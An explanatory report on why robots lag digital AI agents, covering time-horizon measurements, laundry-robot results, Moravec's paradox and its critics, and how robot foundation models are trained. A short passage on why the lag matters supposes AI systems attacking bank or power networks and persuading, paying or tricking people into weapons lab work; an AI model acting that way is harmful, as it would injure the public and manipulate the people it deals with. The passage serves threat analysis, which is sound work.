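# Robotics progress since 2023 and the gap between digital and physical AI capability

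## What the gap between digital and physical capability is

Artificial intelligence has advanced much further at computer work than at manual work. Digital agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software alone, can now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person days, but robots still fail at chores that most adults do without thinking. Roboticists noticed a version of this pattern decades ago and named it Moravec's paradox.

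The usual measure of digital agents comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Opus 4.6 estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Since May 2026, METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

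METR then added longer tasks and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the task length for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week of human time, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. It also applies best to tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

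Real research work is harder for agents than METR's original tasks. By OpenAI's own count, which the Russian technology site iXBT relays in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's chart gives a time horizon 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. So "a working week" overstates what agents do in practice, though they do complete hours of skilled work on their own.

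The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports that its robots successfully fold T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research institute Epoch AI, add that the robots take at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. These figures date from February 2026, and laundry is one of the two household chores they place closest to real use.

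### What a robot needs in order to act

A digital agent reads text or images and sends back text or commands. A robot also needs a body, and any part of that body can fail.

Robots sense mostly with cameras, though some also have touch or force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after training on more examples.

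A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. After each small movement, the cameras capture the new scene and the policy computes the next movement. One common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which Anthropic describes as a pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions. Developers train many policies on recordings of a person performing the task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation.

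A better control policy cannot remove the limits set by a robot's motors, hands and batteries. Loki Robotics' one-armed, wheeled cleaning robot cannot tie up a rubbish bag. The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

How hard a task is for a robot depends above all on whether it involves manipulation, which means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects, as opposed to moving through space. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can stray 10 centimetres from its path without harm, while the same error makes it miss a glass. The contact forces in manipulation are also hard to simulate, so practice in simulation carries over less well to the real world. Taking out the rubbish requires both manipulation and moving through space. Loki's robot carried a bag through a building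 and rode the lift, at about a tenth of human speed and with a person taking over remotely in many unusual cases. As of February 2026, no robot had shown that it could pull the bag out of an indoor bin and close it.

### Three lags

The claim that robots are behind can refer to three delays, all of which apply to a task such as folding laundry. The capability lag is the time between AI matching people at digital work and robots matching people at physical work in tests. The deployment lag is the time between a robot succeeding in tests and doing the job reliably at an acceptable cost. The scale lag is the time between building a useful robot and having enough of them to replace human labour across industries.

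Laundry robots have improved greatly in tests but still don't match people. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in, which is good evidence of transfer (success with objects, rooms, tasks or robots that were not in the training data). But the company's robots take about five times as long as a person to fold towels and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt, and someone has to button the shirts first. Rivière and Denain grade laundry "validated in lab", the middle of five grades that run from "early research stage" to "production deployment". Their standard allows a robot to be ten times slower than an average person, so meeting it does not mean matching people, and the capability lag for laundry remains open. Nobody can say when that lag began, because there is no clear date on which AI matched people at digital work, and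 digital agents still fall short where work calls for judgment.

Deployment requires higher reliability, because small failure rates add up. If a robot folds each garment correctly 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it has only a 36% chance of folding a load of twenty without a mistake. At 99.4% per garment, the chance rises to 89%. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA Robotics' robot reached 99.4% with napkins, folding more than 850 in a continuous 24-hour run without human help, at roughly 60% of human speed. The company then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But a commercial laundry can give a robot only flat rectangles, while a family's laundry includes jeans, sweaters and unbuttoned shirts. DYNA has largely closed the deployment lag for towels, but Rivière and Denain found no commercial robot that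 handles the full range of basic clothing.

Cost depends partly on speed. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people and argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for it. The longer hours make up only part of the difference, because at those speeds 20 hours of robot work equals 2 to 7 hours of human work, which is less than one ordinary shift. Slowness may not matter in a home, where the owner can be out while the robot folds laundry, but price does. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. They say Figure's humanoid, which has folded towels in demonstrations, costs $130,000.

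The scale lag would remain even after somebody built a cheap robot that could fold anything. DYNA's 200,000 towels come to about 2,200 a day across all ten clients. Replacing the people who fold laundry in hotels, hospitals and homes would take an enormous number of such robots, plus the motors, batteries and repair crews to keep them running, and laundry is only one of thousands of jobs. Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units, but most have limited autonomy, so the number of robots already in service is a poor measure of progress toward that scale.

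### Why no single number compares the two sides

METR can express a software agent's ability as a length of time because, on its tasks, human working time predicts difficulty fairly well. To compare domains, METR models the odds of success on a task that takes a human time t as exp(β × log₂(h/t)), where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original software tasks, β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

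An agent's time horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 99% horizon of only 12 minutes, if the curve held that far. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Yet warehouses ordinarily require 99% success, and the roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed say that robots that pick and move goods there exceed it. The best-known figures for digital agents therefore assume a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a warehouse robot.

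Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

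Robot researchers report success rate, speed relative to a person, and transfer. The time a task takes a person would be a poor measure of its difficulty for robots, since many of the hard chores are short. Repeating a short chore does not make it a long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and by the same rule DYNA's 24-hour run is a very short task done 850 times.

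Success rates depend on which tasks the tester picks. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. That is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate on T-shirts because the tasks differ. In the same index (Stanford HAI, 2026), digital agents fail about one attempt in three, but subtracting one failure rate from the other would be meaningless.

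Physical trials are also slow and expensive. METR's evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. When the Toyota Research Institute compared robot policies, it ran 47,000 trials in simulation and 1,800 on real robots. To run fewer trials, some researchers use tournaments such as RoboArena, which *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* compares to Elo ratings in chess. A tournament ranks policies against each other but doesn't measure how close any of them is to human performance.

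### Time horizons beyond software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR researchers tried to extend the organization's measure to other fields. They took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and fitted the same kind of curve. They used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software because driving already has a natural measure, the average time between failures.

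Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions clustered between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows to about 500 times its original length, while one that doubles every 20 months grows to about 3.5 times.

This evidence suggests that physical competence grows more slowly, but it is thin. It covers only one company's cars, and driving is movement through space, the easier half of robotics. Tesla's data also came from real roads, while all the other data came from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work and easier to improve on. Some of the difference in pace may come from this mismatch rather than from driving being physical. The same study found a large gap within digital work. In March 2025, horizons for operating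 a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they grew at a similar rate. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined.

METR's summary of its results gives no time horizon for manipulation. As a possible follow-up experiment, METR lists collecting task-by-task scores from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, to test whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots. If they aren't, a time horizon for folding or assembly would mean very little.

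### Why the lag matters

Only some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI require physical work. An AI system could attack a bank's network or a power company's control software without any. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, and an AI system without capable robots would have to get people to do it by persuading, paying or tricking them. The lag in physical capability matters most in scenarios where AI replaces all human labour. That would take self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and expand themselves without human workers. A few excellent robots in a laboratory would not be enough to mine the ore, run the chip factories and repair the power lines.

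## Moravec's paradox, its explanations and its critics

How long robots will lag behind digital AI depends partly on the cause of the lag, and the best-known explanation dates from the 1980s. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

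*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind this claim. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but nobody had built a machine that could reliably move ordinary chess pieces.

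By Moravec's rough estimate, an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, but they had no competition before computers.

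Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, had reached a similar view by building a robot. In *Easy Things Are Hard* (Minsky, 1986), a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he recalls trying with Seymour Papert to make a machine stack children's blocks. They needed hundreds of small programs and had trouble even keeping the robot from reusing blocks already in its tower. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and that people overlook this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

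Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, blamed early AI researchers' idea of intelligence. He wrote in 2002 that they equated it with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration. They did not treat things small children do without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking from the bedroom to the living room, as signs of intelligence.

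### From observation to forecast

The skills that were hard for computers in 1988 are well documented, but using them to forecast which jobs machines will take over last requires assuming that the same skills will stay hardest as computers and methods improve. People often make such forecasts without defending that assumption. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker used the paradox to predict that machines would threaten stock analysts, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. The newsletter Interconnects has called the paradox a wall that will prevent robotics from taking off.

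Moravec explicitly forecast that computers would eventually match human physical skills. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

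Moravec thought the pace of machine progress depended on computing power. He estimated that a robot would need a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected home computers to reach that before 2030.

Moravec's dates for robots were much too early. In 1991 he predicted that between 2000 and 2010 general-purpose robots would climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, using computers that performed a billion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) mentions that a company called Seegrid was already building vehicles with about that much computing power. The vehicles could navigate on their own but couldn't cook. Computing power had arrived on schedule, but it wasn't enough to produce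 the robot he had predicted.

The order of Moravec's forecast has also held up only in part. *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes robotics executives who called parkour and backflips misleading signs of progress. At the time, robots were still only close to mastering door handles. Yet locomotion is far older than the human hand, so if age alone determined difficulty, legs should have given engineers more trouble than hands. Chatbots also converse fluently, which is at least part of the social interaction that Moravec placed among the last abilities machines would master.

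### Erdil's version of the argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a 2024 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil tries to repair the evolutionary explanation. Erdil points out that basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so a skill's age alone can't explain the paradox.

His argument starts with how little the genome can store compared with the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse holds the equivalent of one 8-bit weight in an artificial neural network, the brain stores about 100 terabytes. The human genome has around 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each can hold about 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400), less than 1/100,000 of the space the brain's weights would need. Moravec noted the same mismatch in 1998, writing that an insect's genome has room to specify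 the connections of all its neurons but a human's doesn't.

Erdil infers from this that evolution, unlike a developer training a network, could shape only the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and that each person has to learn the rest. He also estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation, so 10¹⁴ synapses perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of 30, so the total by then is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

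Erdil's next premise is that leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computation and learn from much more data than a person does. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman. Erdil reasons that since they are not, the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some skills.

Erdil expects the best ones where a skill is old and being better at it greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread to most of the bacteria in a laboratory population. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is less useful to an individual animal, because a good communicator gains little when everyone else is bad at it. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too new.

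AI can still overtake a well-designed brain by learning from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate tasks early when evolution did little to optimise humans for them and training data are plentiful. Language meets both conditions, but robot control meets neither, because evolution did much more to optimise human movement and recordings of robots at work are scarce.

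Erdil also proposes estimating how much evolution has optimised a skill by looking at how much people differ in it. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He expects AI to take over a task sooner when there is a larger gap between the median person and the best after equal training. This would also explain why the paradox surprises people, because they call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well.

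Small differences between people in a skill may mean that evolution has strongly optimized the skill, but they may also mean that the task is trivial. Nearly every adult can tell whether a room is lit, for example, and so can a cheap sensor. Erdil concedes that the measure doesn't always work and treats it as one signal among many.

His early candidates include the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, and writing, music and digital art. They also include the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, though he expects AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. He leaves teachers and pharmacists out of this later group because, although they work in person, they don't need complex motor skills.

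The weakest step in Erdil's argument is the one from genomes to particular skills. His arithmetic shows that genes can't store the brain's weights, but not that the brain learns movement with a better algorithm than it uses for reasoning. If the brain uses one algorithm for both, evolution's long refinement of movement also improved reasoning, and the lag in robotics needs another explanation. Erdil himself calls his picture speculative.

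### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. He explained why in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

He objects that nobody has tested the claim. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. AI researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them, which come from only two of the four possible combinations. Playing soccer is easy for people and hard for AI, so it makes a good research problem. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI, so it makes a good product. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and they tend to avoid tasks that are hard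 for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

Selective choice of tasks could create the appearance of a paradox where none exists. Suppose a fair sample of 100 tasks had 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would be 0. If researchers ignored the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 50 would be −1.

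This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. But AI researchers didn't choose which jobs exist, so it does less damage to the narrower claim that matters for robotics, that machines learn manual jobs later than other paid jobs. Someone could test that claim by drawing tasks at random from a list of occupations, and Narayanan's argument gives no reason to expect a particular result.

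The lag may also have causes that do not involve evolution, including researchers' choices. Narayanan regards the paradox as a statement about what the AI community finds worthwhile to work on. The article *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the difference in progress to robotics having fewer resources.

Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in narrow domains with complete rules, like chess, but fail quickly outside them. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which Moravec's followers themselves say is hard for AI.

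Moravec had already granted much of this in 1991, when he grouped common sense with perception and movement and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Researchers still dispute whether abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Narayanan suspects that it can't be learned without the older abilities underneath it. If he is right, abstract reasoning is not a thin new layer of thought that computers could master before those abilities.

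Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision, which people once cited, like robotics, as a hard problem that illustrated the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they needed graphics processors to make them work. Narayanan concludes that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics at any time, and that relying on the paradox to rule one out is false comfort.

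Erdil can answer that vision did come late compared with arithmetic, since computers multiplied ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s. But they did this before they could produce fluent English, even though language evolved far more recently than vision. The abundance of photographs doesn't explain this order either, because text was plentiful too. A defender of the paradox would have to say that outlining objects is only a small part of seeing, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test.

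The vision precedent is a weaker guide to when robots will improve. Robotics already has deep learning and graphics processors, so something else must be holding it back, perhaps a lack of data. Unlike an image classifier, a robot changes what it has to deal with next each time it moves, and its mistakes can break things. The history of computer vision shows that a field can advance quickly after being stuck for decades, but not that robotics is about to do so.

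### Reasoning in 2026

In his January essay, Narayanan called reasoning that could replace human experts in fields like law or science "still very much unsolved". Results published since then support him only in part. Programming, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules, yet AI agents now complete long software tasks, so his contrast between closed and open domains doesn't explain their success.

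He also suggests that AI may lack verifiers in some fields, meaning ways to get fast, accurate feedback on an answer. This explanation fits better. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Software is closer to chess because a developer can run a program and test it. It is hard to check automatically whether an AI evaluation is good, which may be why models did so badly when METR asked them to design some.

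OpenAI's figures on research work fit his argument less well, because its agents' success rate has at least doubled since March. The company chose and counted these tasks itself, and an agent that fails more than half the time doesn't replace a researcher. In February 2026, AI as Normal Technology announced a paper by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the gap between capability and reliability. Still, after such a quick rise, it is risky to assume that open-ended work will stay hard for AI.

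Unless Moravec's supporters specify in advance which reasoning tasks count as new, no result could prove them wrong. They can attribute any remaining failures to a lack of common sense and so group them with the old, hard skills.

### What each view predicts for 2023 to 2026

Robots can do backflips, which counts against the version of Moravec's paradox in which a skill's evolutionary age determines its difficulty. If that version were right, robots should have lagged in all physical skills since 2023, in walking as much as in handling objects.

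Erdil's version predicts more specifically that walking should improve sooner than manipulation, because simulated practice transfers better to real walking than to real manipulation. Manipulation should improve as developers collect more recordings, and robots should do worst on tasks with few recordings. Robots should also need far more practice than a person to learn the same skill, though that alone would prove little, since language models also need far more text than a person reads. A robot that learned an unfamiliar chore to a human standard from a handful of demonstrations would be strong evidence against his version.

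If robotics lagged mainly because it had less money and fewer researchers, progress should speed up as investment grows. But money also buys training data, so faster progress would also fit Erdil's view. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare older and newer robots trained on similar amounts of data.

Narayanan predicts no order, so slow progress in robotics can't refute his view. A sudden jump would support it, especially if success rates on unfamiliar tasks went from poor to nearly human within a year or two. His view is easier to test on digital work. If the availability of verifiers limits progress, agents should keep doing much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks without them. That explanation would fail if the gap closed.

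## How robot foundation models work and where their data comes from

Erdil blames part of the robotics lag on a shortage of recordings of robots at work. Since 2023, developers have tried to reduce their need for such recordings with robot foundation models, which are policies that they pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks or robots. They expect a network that already recognises a mug and can interpret the phrase "behind the kettle" to need fewer robot recordings than one trained from scratch.

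### From text tokens to continuous motion

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, was an early vision-language-action model. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with networks that answer questions about pictures and trained them to write movements as text. Each movement is written as eight whole numbers. Three set how far the robot's hand shifts, three set how far it turns, one sets the gripper, and one signals that the task is finished. Apart from the finish signal, each number stands for one of 256 equal steps, and each step has its own token, the unit in which language models read and write. This let the network learn movements by the same method it had used to learn words.

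Pretraining on web data helped RT-2 carry out some commands that never appeared in its robot data, such as choosing a rock to use as a hammer. But it didn't teach the robot new ways of handling things. RT-2's physical skills were limited to those in its robot data, which was recorded from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months.

Writing movements as text was also slow. The largest version of RT-2, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on remote servers, produced one to three movements a second, or at most 24 numbers a second. A two-armed robot that makes 50 movements a second, with 14 numbers in each, needs 700 numbers a second.

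Other researchers addressed the shortage of data by pooling recordings. Open X-Embodiment combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and developers used it to train Octo, a small model with 93 million parameters, and OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion that still wrote movements as tokens. According to *CogACT* (2024), which describes a later model, Octo and OpenVLA were trained only on the recordings of single-arm robots with at least one camera watching from outside. CogACT's developers applied the same filter and dropped two datasets that looked too different from the rest, which left 400,000 recordings.

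Physical Intelligence's π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), introduced in October 2024, represents movements as continuous numbers instead of text tokens. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) added a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", to a vision-language network of 3 billion. The action expert produces 50 movements at once. They trained the model on Open X-Embodiment and about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, which covered seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. To fit different robot bodies into one model, they wrote every movement as a list of 18 numbers, with zeros in the places a robot didn't use.

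Most large VLAs now have a similar design. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pretrained vision-language network joined to a part that generates movements by gradually removing noise. The paper lists Nvidia's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoids, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics among recent VLAs. Physical Intelligence trained its next model, π0.5, on web data and more varied robot data so that it would work better in unfamiliar places (*Beyond Which*, 2026).

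Developers have also tried much larger vision-language networks. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports that performance on four simulated benchmarks improved as the network grew, up to 552 billion parameters, and that the gain was most useful where robot data were scarce or contact had to be precise. The largest version could still control a robot with delays under a second, but it needed more hardware.

Developers generally build world action models on networks pretrained on video, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper by the robotics team at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Early versions generated a visual plan and then translated it into movements, while many newer ones predict the future scene and the movements together. Video seems a natural starting point for robotics because, unlike captioned photographs, it shows how objects move.

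### One control cycle

Suppose a π0-type robot is told to "fold the towel". At the start of each cycle, it takes two or three camera images and reads its own joint angles. The vision-language network processes the images and the instruction once and stores the result. The action expert then puts random numbers in a table with 50 rows, one for each upcoming movement. Over ten rounds, it uses the stored result and the joint angles to adjust the whole table, gradually turning the random numbers into a smooth sequence of joint movements. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new images and starts again.

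The adjusting method is called flow matching. During training, the developers take a recorded run of movements, mix it with noise, and teach the network which way to change the mixture to recover the recording. The training loss is:

L(θ) = E ‖ v(A(τ), o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², where A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here A is the recorded run of 50 movements, and o is what the robot observed when the run began: the images, the instruction and the joint angles. The symbol ε is a table of random numbers the same size as A. The number τ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the mixture A(τ), which is pure noise at 0 and the recorded movement at 1. The change the network outputs is v, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and E is the average over many recordings, noise tables and values of τ. Training adjusts θ to make L small.

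The target A − ε is the straight path from the noise, ε, to the recorded motion, A. Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but that version would push the robot away from the recorded motion when used with their own rule for generating movements. Wu and colleagues use the same method and print A − ε.

For a single joint with a recorded value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Three quarters of the path remains, so adding 0.75 × 1.2 to −0.1 gives the recorded value of 0.8.

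When the robot is working, it has no recording to aim at, so the action expert starts from noise and repeatedly applies A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δv, where δ is the step size. With δ = 0.1, it turns noise into movement in ten steps.

Flow matching handles the different ways people do the same task. If half the recordings reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts one best answer may average the two paths and steer the robot into the cup. Flow matching starts from random points, some of which lead to the left path and others to the right.

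The robot doesn't follow the whole plan, because the scene changes as it moves. Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 of its 50 planned movements, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of its robots, before switching to a new plan. The robot keeps moving while the model computes the next plan, so in *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues simulate delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training to make successive plans join smoothly. Because every round adds delay, they also cut the ten rounds to five, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the movements the robot has just made instead of from noise.

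### What π0.7 adds to the prompt

The flow-matching loss measures how closely the network's movements match a recording. It doesn't measure whether a towel ended up folded, so a clumsy recording counts as much as a good one. Black and colleagues addressed this by training π0 in two stages. The first used varied recordings, including mistakes and recoveries, because perfect recordings alone would rarely show how to recover from a mistake. The second used good recordings selected for each task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest.

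Ai and colleagues keep bad recordings in π0.7's main training data and label them. A note attached to each recording gives its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch. One example prompt names the task (peel vegetables) and the current step (pick up the peeler), then specifies a length of 8,000 time steps (2 minutes 40 seconds at 50 steps a second), quality 5 and no mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

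The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which are pictures of what each camera should see a few seconds later. A picture can show how to grip a fridge handle, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door". A separate network generates new images whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The policy then only has to find the movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one. Because the image network learned from web pictures and videos, the robot can benefit from data that contains no robot movements. The use of subgoal images brings π0.7 close to a world action model, although its movements still come from a VLA.

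Ai and colleagues include subgoal images in only a quarter of training examples and randomly leave out other parts of the prompt, so that π0.7 can also work without them. When they removed either the quality notes or the recordings of earlier models from training, π0.7 did worse on all four tasks they compared. Labelling bad data takes work, though, because people have to supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

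### Where the recordings come from

Most robot recordings come from teleoperation, which pairs camera images with the movements of that robot's joints, exactly the data a policy needs. But each hour of recording takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* adds that such recordings tend to repeat a narrow set of tasks in a few places. Generalist, a robotics company that collects its data in another way, says operators also work slowly, partly because they can't feel the forces on the robot's fingers.

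Hand-held grippers let people collect training data without a robot. A person does the task with a pair of grippers while cameras record the scene. Xiaomi used them to collect more than 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. To label the recordings, its team cut them into equal pieces and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each one, which took about two weeks.

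These recordings don't show how a robot's arm should reach the same positions, and they are labeled with descriptions of how a scene changes rather than with instructions. Xiaomi therefore trained the model further on about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. Generalist says its model GEN-1, announced in April 2026, needs much less robot data. It pretrained GEN-1 without any, using half a million hours of data from devices that people wore while working, and then used about one hour of robot data for each task it reports.

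Ordinary video of people is cheaper still, but it doesn't record the forces they use or any robot's joint angles. Developers have to estimate the hand movements and convert them into robot movements, or use the video only to teach the network what usually happens next. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes a training set with 10,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint and 50,000 hours of data from robots. In *RotVLA* (2026), adding such human video to robot data improved results further, but the tests were in simulation.

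Simulators can produce recordings without wearing out a robot, and they know the exact position of every object, but contact remains their weak point.

A robot can also learn from its own practice. In reinforcement learning, it tries a task, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. This corrects the main fault of copying, because the training signal comes from the result of the task. But practice on real robots runs no faster than real time, someone or something must judge each attempt, and the robot needs some successes to learn from. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of an earlier model, π0.6, on tasks such as making espresso. It then added recordings of the specialists' practice to π0.7's training data, so that one general model could copy them.

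### Whether more data helps

To test how performance scales with data, Xiaomi's team pretrained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. They gave each version the same further training, then tested it on four household tasks with unfamiliar rooms and objects. Without the gripper data, the model succeeded 26% of the time. With 2,500 hours it reached 53%, and with the full 20,000 hours it reached 75%. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 percentage points.

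The failure rate fell by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the data, from 47% at 2,500 hours to 31% at 10,000 and 25% at 20,000, so the benefit of each additional hour shrank quickly. Four tasks are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, and some of the success rates appear to come from small samples. The shoe-tidying scores for three model sizes, 58%, 75% and 92%, would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials. Xiaomi's final model used all 100,000 hours, but the team lacked the computing budget to run the scaling test beyond 20,000.

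Success also rose with model size, from 61% with about 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. The amount of data had a larger effect on how accurately the models predicted movements, and the team concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

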